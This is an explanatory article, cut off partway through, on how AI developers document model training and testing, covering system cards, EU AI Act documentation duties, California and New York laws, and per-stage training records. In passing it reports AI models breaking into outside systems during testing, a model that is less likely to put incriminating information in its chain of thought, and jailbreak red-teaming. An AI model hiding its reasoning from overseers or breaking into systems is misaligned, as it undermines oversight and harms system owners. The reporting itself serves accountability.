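# Documenting how AI models are trained and tested: what to disclose and what can stay confidential

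## What a training and testing description is and who reads it

Companies that develop large AI models write accounts of how they trained and tested each one. They publish some of these accounts and file others with regulators. The best known is the system card, which many developers call a model card. It is a public report that accompanies a new model and mainly covers its test results, risks and safeguards (measures that limit harmful use or behaviour). Almost nobody outside the company can watch the training or repeat all of the tests, so customers, scientists and governments rely largely on the developer's account of the model.

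A single test score can depend on much of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems. (Version 5.2 has since succeeded both models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) MathArena, which maintains the test, takes new problems each month from the abstracts of recent papers on the preprint server arXiv.

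Readers need some details about the test. Mythos 5.1 attempted each problem four times, at its maximum reasoning setting and without tools, so the score represents 179 correct answers out of 196. With tools, it got 184. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% on MathArena's leaderboard, which would be 170 out of 196 if MathArena also allowed four attempts. Mythos 5.1's lead without tools would then be nine answers, equivalent to about two problems.

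The rest concerns training. The problems come from abstracts posted in June 2026, the month the model's knowledge ends. An abstract often states the paper's main result. Anthropic writes that some of these abstracts may have entered the training data, a problem usually called train-test overlap or contamination, and that it has not checked. The 91.33% could therefore reflect how well the model solves new problems, or partly how well it recalls published answers, and more detail about the test would not settle which. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the caveat beside the score.

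### How a large model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in real text, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the true token gets a higher probability next time. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 for a token given a 50% probability and 4.6 for one given 1%. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text data for that model, released in September 2026,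 at more than 10 trillion tokens.

A pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it to do so in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In one part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers by the same next-token method. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a person choosing the better of two answers, a program that checks whether code runs correctly, or a second model with a marking guide. Because the model learns to produce whatever its particular grader scores highly, a developer who says only that it "underwent reinforcement learning" leaves out important information about what it was trained to do.

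Reinforcement learning also produced the reasoning models that now dominate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that training teaches the company's models to write a long chain of thought, their visible reasoning, before they answer, and to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Users can often choose how much reasoning the model writes through an "effort" setting, which affects both score and cost.

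Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, or snapshots at Anthropic. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Even a sound test of an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version can poorly reflect the product that customers receive.

### How developers test it

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark's name often identifies little more than the tasks. The evaluation protocol is the full set of choices behind a score: the checkpoint, the prompts and tools, the size of the budget, the number of runs, and the person or system that did the marking.

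Tools alone can double a model's score. On Chartography, a benchmark of 100 chart-reading tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% unaided and 86.2% when Anthropic let it run code and crop images. Software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts is called a scaffold. Scores can also depend on the grader. On DRACO, a benchmark in which another model grades research reports, Anthropic warns that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of systems stays the same.

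Safeguards can also change a score while the weights stay the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is probably real, and the safeguards are the most likely cause.

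Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance. It matters most for dangerous capabilities, since a low score may reflect the testers' lack of effort more than the model's ability. Red-teaming goes further and has people or other models play the attacker. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so OpenAI could see whether the model also resisted unfamiliar attacks. Here again, readers need to know something about the training to understand the result.

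### Four kinds of document

The terms "model card" and "system card" once had separate meanings. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), still distinguished them. It said that a model card covers one model, while a system card covers a whole product, often with several models working together. The difference matters for a product like OpenAI's GPT-5, which used a router to pass each request to a faster model or a reasoning model, so testing either model alone did not test the whole product. Developers now use the labels loosely, and *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) sensibly demands that each document state what it counts as "the system".

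A technical report is an engineering account of how a team built a model, written for other engineers and researchers. It may include the architecture, the data mixture, the training method and the experiments behind each choice, but a document can be called a technical report without including any of these.

An evaluation report records one inquiry, giving its question, the version tested, the method, the result and the result's uncertainty. Outside testers often write these reports. One example is the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. An early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in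 a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra refused such requests in early November therefore depended on the variant, and readers can see this only in a report with this much detail.

The last kind is the confidential regulatory file, which a developer gives to a public authority but does not publish. NTIA mentions information about large training runs as one example. Such a file can include details that would help competitors or attackers.

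Regulation also requires public documents, and these can differ a great deal from the system card for the same model. The section on data and training in the GPT-6 Astra card has three paragraphs and names no dataset. The public summary that OpenAI prepared under EU law, dated one day earlier, names Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages) as a source of text. It also lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data. But the form for the summary requires sizes only in broad ranges, and "more than 10 trillion tokens" could mean 11 trillion or 200 trillion.

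### From datasheets to 300-page system cards

This kind of documentation began with datasets. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet describing its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a structured record of a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, the data behind it and its known limits. Developers of large language models quickly adopted model cards, and many cited Mitchell's paper as their template. Meta introduced system cards in 2022.

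NTIA found that they filled it in very unevenly. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a filtered web collection called CCNet, 4.5% from the code site GitHub, and so on. For Llama 2, a few months later, it mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training method and dataset construction from its GPT-4 report. BigScience, a research collaboration, documented its BLOOMZ model with a short model card, a detailed dataset card and a paper on the fine-tuning method. NTIA complained that readers could not tell whether a gap was due to the nature of the system or an executive's decision.

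Since then the documents have grown much longer, at least at some companies. The review *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card of November 2025 with Google's brief overview of tests for Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026 the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, whose author reads these cards regularly and admits to skimming the parts that have changed little.

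Nearly all of the growth has gone into testing, so a modern system card is mostly a testing document with a short note on training at the front. *Behold Mythos!* still lists the parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and training methods of the 319-page release as undisclosed. The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, and its section on training data and process fits on one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful difference between the training summary for version 5.2, released in November, and the earlier ones.

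### What different readers need

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. They found mixed evidence that documentation improves governance. They also concluded that no single document can serve every group equally well, which makes sense because the main readers have different aims.

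A downstream provider, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, wants to know how the model will behave in that product. It needs scores for the version it can buy, tested with the safeguards that come with it. For a company with general access to Fable 5.1, the relevant Terminal-Bench score is 55.8%. That company would also want to know that in some of Anthropic's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over when the safeguards blocked a cybersecurity request. If the company plans to fine-tune a model on its own data, Winecoff and Bogen raise the further concern that protections against harmful outputs may not hold afterward.

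Scientists who want to repeat a result need the whole protocol. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic gives the token limit, the grading model, the search tools and the list of websites that it blocked because they discuss the questions. Scientists also need to know when a developer has changed its account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the model had trained only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test portion. Anthropic also replaced the card's chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained. Anyone who relied on the first version to test the model on the public puzzles would have been misled.

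Other corrections are smaller but still matter for replication. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic changed the effort setting for one result from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now rightly begins with a change log.

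A regulator reads the description to check the developer's claims. For example, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. To check this, the regulator needs the definition of each threshold, the tests behind the judgment, the model version tested and, most importantly, some idea of what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that the biological tests of Mythos 5.2 lack this, because the scores rise with each model and readers are not told how high they would have to go to change the conclusion. The regulator may also need to see material that would be unsafe to publish.

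Members of the public usually have simpler questions, such as whether a model is safe for their child and whether the company trained it on their conversations. A 300-page card is a bad place to look for the answers. The EU summary is far better for the second question. In it, OpenAI states that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. NTIA discusses a short standard label, like the nutrition panel on food, with fuller documents available for those who want them. Keeping several versions consistent takes more work, but most people would never open a single full-length document.

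### Description, release and explanation

Describing how a model was made is different from releasing it. Meta let people download Llama 2's weights but said very little about the data. A developer can also describe its data sources, graders and tests in detail while keeping the weights, the data and the code to itself. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a company can have complete internal documentation and show outsiders none of it.

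A description of training will not explain a particular answer either. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave them one piece of medical advice and not another will learn little from the size of the dataset or the design of the grader, because these facts concern tendencies across millions of answers. The visible reasoning may tell them more, since it belongs to that answer, but the model writes that text too and may leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

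## What the law requires developers to write down

The law now partly determines how much developers write down. The European Union's AI Act requires them to describe how they trained a model and why they made the main choices, but most of that description goes into a file that only regulators can request. California requires developers to publish documents, but they can comply without describing their training methods. Neither jurisdiction gives the public a right to know what a model's training rewarded.

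### Who has to document a model in the EU

The Act places its duties on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that these duties apply wherever the provider is based, so American and Chinese companies have to comply too. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for the authorities, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. All four duties come from Article 53.

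Which rules apply depends largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the Commission text in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations, and as a model with "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide for providers, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), summarises these as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack.

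These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market when the duties began, so an older model may still lack a compliant file. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so this grace period does not apply to it.

### What goes in the regulators' file

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Part of it is a product description covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence.

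The rest of the documentation covers the model's development. The provider must describe its training methods and techniques, its key design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. It must describe the data, including where it came from, how much there was, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It must also give the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption.

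One item in the annex requires the provider to state "what the model is designed to optimise for". This is easy to answer for pretraining, since every developer minimises roughly the same prediction error. For reinforcement learning, a useful answer would describe the graders, but the annex does not mention them. A provider could write "helpful and safe responses" and argue that this met the requirement.

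Annex XI also requires providers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing (internal or external red-teaming), their alignment training and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

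The annex's list is decent but much less specific than an evaluation protocol. It omits the checkpoint, the number of attempts per task, the tools and the grader. It doesn't name train-test overlap either, though Anthropic's admission that it had not checked ArXivMath for overlap would arguably belong under "limitations". Regulators who want these details may have to ask for them.

### What downstream providers receive

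Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets a shorter list for downstream providers. The developer must give them the product description, the technical means of integrating the model, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information on how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. The developer must also tell them the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated.

The list leaves out training methods, design rationale, compute, energy and, more surprisingly, test results. A hospital software company therefore has no right under Annex XII to know how often a model gets drug doses wrong, even if the provider has measured it.

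The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Under its transparency chapter, set out by Oliver and Bommasani in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories promise to give a downstream provider any further information it requests and needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, or to meet its own legal duties. They have 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances. Signatories can still protect trade secrets, so the hospital software company would have a good argument for getting the error rate but a weak one for getting the test questions.

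### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter combines both annexes in one form. Signatories do not have to use the form, but they must document everything in it. They must keep this documentation up to date, retain old versions until ten years after the model's release and protect the records from unintended changes. Most providers of free, open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model needs to document only the modification.

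The table below follows the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. "Authorities" means national regulators and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. "All" means these authorities and downstream providers. A dash means the form recommends no length.

| Field | What the provider enters, and how precisely | Recommended words | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
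| Provider and model name | Legal name, unique model identifier, public versions covered | – | All |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a secure hash or web endpoint | – | Authorities |
| Release dates | First release anywhere; first release in the EU | – | All |
| Model dependencies | Names of any earlier models that the provider modified | – | All |
| Architecture | General description | 20 | All |
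| Model design | Key specifications, rationale and assumptions | 100 | Authorities |
| Input and output types | Text, images, audio, video or other | – | All |
| Maximum input size | Limit for each type | – | AI Office, downstream providers |
| Maximum output size | Limit for each type | – | Downstream providers |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | – | AI Office |
| Number of parameters | One of eight ranges, the highest being "more than 1 trillion" | – | National regulators, downstream providers |
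| Distribution channels | List with links and level of access | – | Authorities |
| Distribution channels | List of ways to obtain the model | – | Downstream providers |
| Licence | Link, copy or statement that none exists | – | Authorities |
| Licence | Type of licence or terms of access | – | Downstream providers |
| Additional assets | Any data or code available, with access terms | – | AI Office, downstream providers |
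| Acceptable use policy | Link, copy or statement that none exists | – | All |
| Intended uses | Intended uses, or restricted and prohibited ones | 200 | All |
| Suitable AI systems | Systems that can, or should not, include the model | Up to 300 | All |
| Means of integration | Instructions, infrastructure and tools | 100 | Downstream providers |
| Required hardware | Description with version, if applicable | 100 | Downstream providers |
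| Required software | Description with version, if applicable | 100 | Downstream providers |
| Training design | Stages, methods, key choices, assumptions and optimisation target | 400 | Authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the provider made key training choices | 200 | Authorities |
| Data types | Text, images, audio, video or other | – | All |
| Data provenance | Tick boxes, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data | – | All |
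| Obtaining and selecting data | Methods, annotation, synthetic data and rights to third-party data | 300 | Authorities |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | – | AI Office |
| Amount of data | At least one significant figure | – | National regulators |
| Scope of data | Subjects, regions, languages and types | 200 | Authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning, normalisation and augmentation | 300 | All |
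| Unsuitable sources | Measures to detect illegal content and similar material | 400 | Authorities |
| Bias in data | Measures to address identifiable biases | 200 | Authorities |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, at least one significant figure | – | AI Office |
| Training time | One of four ranges, from under 1 month to over 6 months | – | National regulators |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | – | AI Office |
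| Training compute | Order of magnitude | – | National regulators |
| Compute method | How the provider measured or estimated training compute | – | Authorities |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures, or "N/A" if the provider lacks critical information | – | Authorities |
| Energy method | How the provider measured or estimated energy | 100 | Authorities |
| Compute in use | Operations for a benchmark task, at least two significant figures | – | Authorities |
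| Method for compute in use | The benchmark task and the hardware | – | Authorities |

The form's biggest improvement over public documents is the precision of its numbers. With two significant figures, a provider that enters 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters could have anything from 72.5 to 73.5 billion, but this is far more precise than the open-ended token range in the public summary for GPT-6 Astra. Downstream providers get no token count, and they cannot tell a model with 1.1 trillion parameters from one with 10 trillion.

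That last restriction does not match the wording of the Act. Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the things that downstream providers must receive, and it does not mention ranges. The restriction is presumably meant to protect commercial secrets, and a range is enough for most customers.

The prose fields are much less demanding. Their recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, including 1,400 for the data and 600 for the training process. A provider that follows them could give the AI Office a description of its training stages barely longer than the one-page section in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card.

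The form's sample answer makes this worse. It describes a model that first learns to predict the next word, then trains on human preferences for ten passes through the data to "align the model with human values". It omits who expressed the preferences and what the provider told them to look for, and it doesn't mention programs or other models as graders. A provider that copied this level of detail would tell the AI Office little about how a modern reasoning model learned to behave. Providers may exceed the recommended lengths, and a careful provider should do so here.

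The form also has no field for benchmark scores or safety tests, because it covers only the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk, covers how to document evaluations.

Downstream providers should receive their part of the form without having to ask. The AI Office receives its part only on request, and national regulators have to ask through the AI Office. Each request must give a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for that purpose. All recipients must keep the information confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it, but they can decline.

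### The Model Report and its public summary

Under the safety and security chapter, signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report for each systemic-risk model by the time they release the model, without waiting for a request. The report describes at a high level how the model was developed, including its training method and data, and how the developer intends it to behave. It also covers risk assessments, test results, safeguards and any available reports by outside evaluators.

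Most usefully, the developer must justify its decision to proceed by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Mowshowitz found nothing like this in Anthropic's public account of the biological tests for Mythos 5.2. A regulator with a good Model Report would at least know what evidence should lead the developer to reconsider.

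Signatories give the public only a summarised version, and publish it only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, and developers can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders will rarely be able to check the decision from these high-level results, because the summary need not include the detailed protocol behind them.

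### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is the one document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to increase transparency about training data and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Providers must follow the Commission's template. In it, they list the main data collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, an announcement by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

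OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra is useful but not very precise. For example, a novelist who finds Common Crawl among the sources still does not know whether the company trained on her books.

Many providers were slow to publish even this much. In March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. The duty had applied for seven months by then, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

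### The AI Office starts asking questions

The European Commission's powers to enforce AI Act obligations for providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can now request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

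The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025. If it wants more information, it can make a formal request. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information needed, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send. The Commission can also request information when its scientific panel of independent experts gives good reasons for needing it.

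The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets rules on how providers grant access to a model for direct testing and how the Commission selects independent experts. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers, who can use it to complain if they never received their Annex XII information.

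The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with that date. On 26 August, it quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The 1 September date in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) refers to a later Commission announcement.

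Reports differ on how many companies received the safety questions. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), a Commission spokesman says that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, which probably explains the difference. So more than 30 companies received a request, and a smaller group, whose size the Commission has not announced, also had to answer the safety questions.

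The requests followed several incidents in which AI models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into outside systems during testing. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

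These are sensible priorities after a summer of break-ins, but none of the questions Virkkunen described is about what developers reward in training. The spokesman's phrase "how they train their models" could cover that, or it could refer only to data and copyright. Regulators may therefore not yet have asked about the form's fields on training design and rationale.

### California's two laws

California, by contrast, relies mainly on publication. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Before or when releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report contains information that most product pages already include: the developer's website,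 a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. That framework describes, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds and decides whether to release a model. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

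These lists do not include training methods, the objective, the graders, the compute or the energy. Compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so reinforcement learning can help bring a model under the law, but the developer never has to describe it. SB 53 does not set a standard for testing either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in its *SB 53* (2025) that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer with poor tests could comply by summarising them accurately.

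The law has sensible rules on redaction. A developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers can then at least see that something is missing. NTIA complained that readers of ordinary system cards often cannot tell why a gap exists.

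SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban does not cover most of a system card. For example, Anthropic incorrectly stated which ARC-AGI-1 puzzles Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on. That statement was not about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not have covered it even if it had been deliberate.

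Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause mentions only these large developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its report faces no fine under it. The committee's analysis shows that the bill once had a maximum of $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both to meet objections. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that they also dropped requirements to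 disclose testing.

California's other law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers training data and applies to developers of generative AI more broadly. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of twelve categories of information, including the types of data, how they acquired it, how they cleaned or filtered it, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, partly on trade-secret grounds, but lost in March 2026 and has appealed.

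Together, the two laws require a large developer to publish some information about its data and its risk tests. They require almost no disclosure about the stage in between, when the developer chooses the tasks, graders and rewards that turn a pretrained model into a product.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version that the Future of Privacy Forum used in its 2025 comparison prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

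Those numbers still circulate, but they come from the bill before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

Federal law could override state laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An act of Congress could therefore remove California's publication duties. An executive order cannot do that by itself, so President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

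### What a list of data leaves out

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete account of the training data might not achieve much. Orr accepts that current disclosures are vague. OpenAI's statement under AB 2013 lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which would describe almost any large developer. Companies have a good reason to stay vague, since a detailed list of sources could help people suing them for copyright infringement.

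But Orr's main objection is that more detail of the same kind would not fix the problem, because a list of contents shows what a company included but little about why. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A company could truthfully report that it used "publicly available web data" without disclosing these choices.

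Orr also argues that documentation misrepresents how people build datasets. They improvise and change course, then write up the process as an orderly sequence of steps. The document leaves out the points at which someone could have chosen differently, so the people affected have nothing specific to contest.

Orr is largely right about the public documents but undervalues plain lists. A copyright holder mainly wants to know whether a company copied her work, and she can sue without knowing the company's reasons. A scientist checking whether test data appeared in the training data also needs the contents far more than the reasons for choosing them. And a company asked for its reasons can invent tidy ones afterwards, which is the habit Orr criticises. Records made at the time of the decision would be better evidence of the reasons for it.

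The EU's confidential file comes closer to what Orr wants. Providers have 300 words to explain how they obtained and selected data, and 200 to explain how and why they made their key training choices. That is little space, but these are the right questions, and the AI Office can ask for more information.

Orr writes about datasets, but the argument applies at least as well to reinforcement learning. Someone at the company decides which tasks the model practises, what the marking guide rewards and what to do when the model cheats. A developer could publish every document in its training set without revealing any of those decisions.

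## Describing the training stages, their data and their compute

Providers have about 400 words on the EU's form to describe the design of a model's training. It is best to describe each stage separately, because a statement that is true of one stage can be false of the next. Public web pages may supply nearly all the text used in pretraining but almost none used in post-training, so "trained on public web data" explains little about how the finished model learned to behave.

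Each stage adjusts the weights that the previous one produced. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes this as a nested formula, M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]]. Read from the inside out, the formula starts with random weights and applies pretraining, then mid-training, then post-training. A good description has one record per stage, in that order.

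### What to record for each stage

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The exact version of the weights at the start, or "random weights" |
| Purpose | The ability or behaviour that the stage should add |
| Method | The training technique and, briefly, what it rewarded or minimised |
| Data | Types and named sources, with each source's share of the total |
| Filtering | Each rule, its cut-off and how much it removed |
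| Synthetic data | The amount, and the name and version of the model that wrote it |
| Size | Tokens processed, counting repeats; for reinforcement learning, also tasks and attempts |
| Compute | Number of operations, how the developer calculated it and what it includes |
| End point | What ended the stage, and which checkpoint came out of it |
| Reasons | The alternatives, how they performed and why the developer rejected them |

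Developers vary in how clearly they report even a model's starting checkpoint, which seems simple to disclose. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies. OpenAI writes in the same field for GPT-6 Astra that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Anthropic probably means the same thing but doesn't state it explicitly.

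The entry also matters because training can branch. The American research institute Ai2 made several versions of its open model Olmo 3 from one base model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), one version specialises in explicit reasoning, another specialises in conversation, and a third goes straight to reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers. The description "Post-trained from Olmo 3 7B" would not distinguish these versions, because it would be true of all of them.

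When developers report the size of their training data, they should distinguish what they collected from what they used. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 gathered a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens for pretraining but trained on at most 5.9 trillion, so reporting only the size of the pool would overstate the amount of training data by about half. Ai2 released both the pool and the mix used for training.

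Descriptions of filtering rules should include numbers too. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report for a family of open Swiss models, explains how the developers applied robots.txt files, which websites use to state what crawlers may collect. They looked up the files as they stood in January 2025 and deleted pages from any site that then barred AI crawlers, even pages collected in 2013. They checked the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and kept the data where no file was available. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. A developer who writes only "we respect robots.txt" could mean this, or could mean that its crawler obeyed the file as it stood when each page was collected, which is a much weaker promise.

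The reasons for data choices take the most work to write, and Orr found them missing from lists of data. The Apertus team compared eight data mixtures by training a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on each for 100 billion tokens. The best mixture was 30% DCLM-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and it raised the average benchmark score from 44.7% to 45.4%. The gain was small and came from single runs. The team also ran these trials before applying its legal filters, though it later repeated most of them with the filters on. The report includes all this, so readers can see the reason for the choice and how modest the evidence was.

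### How the record changes from stage to stage

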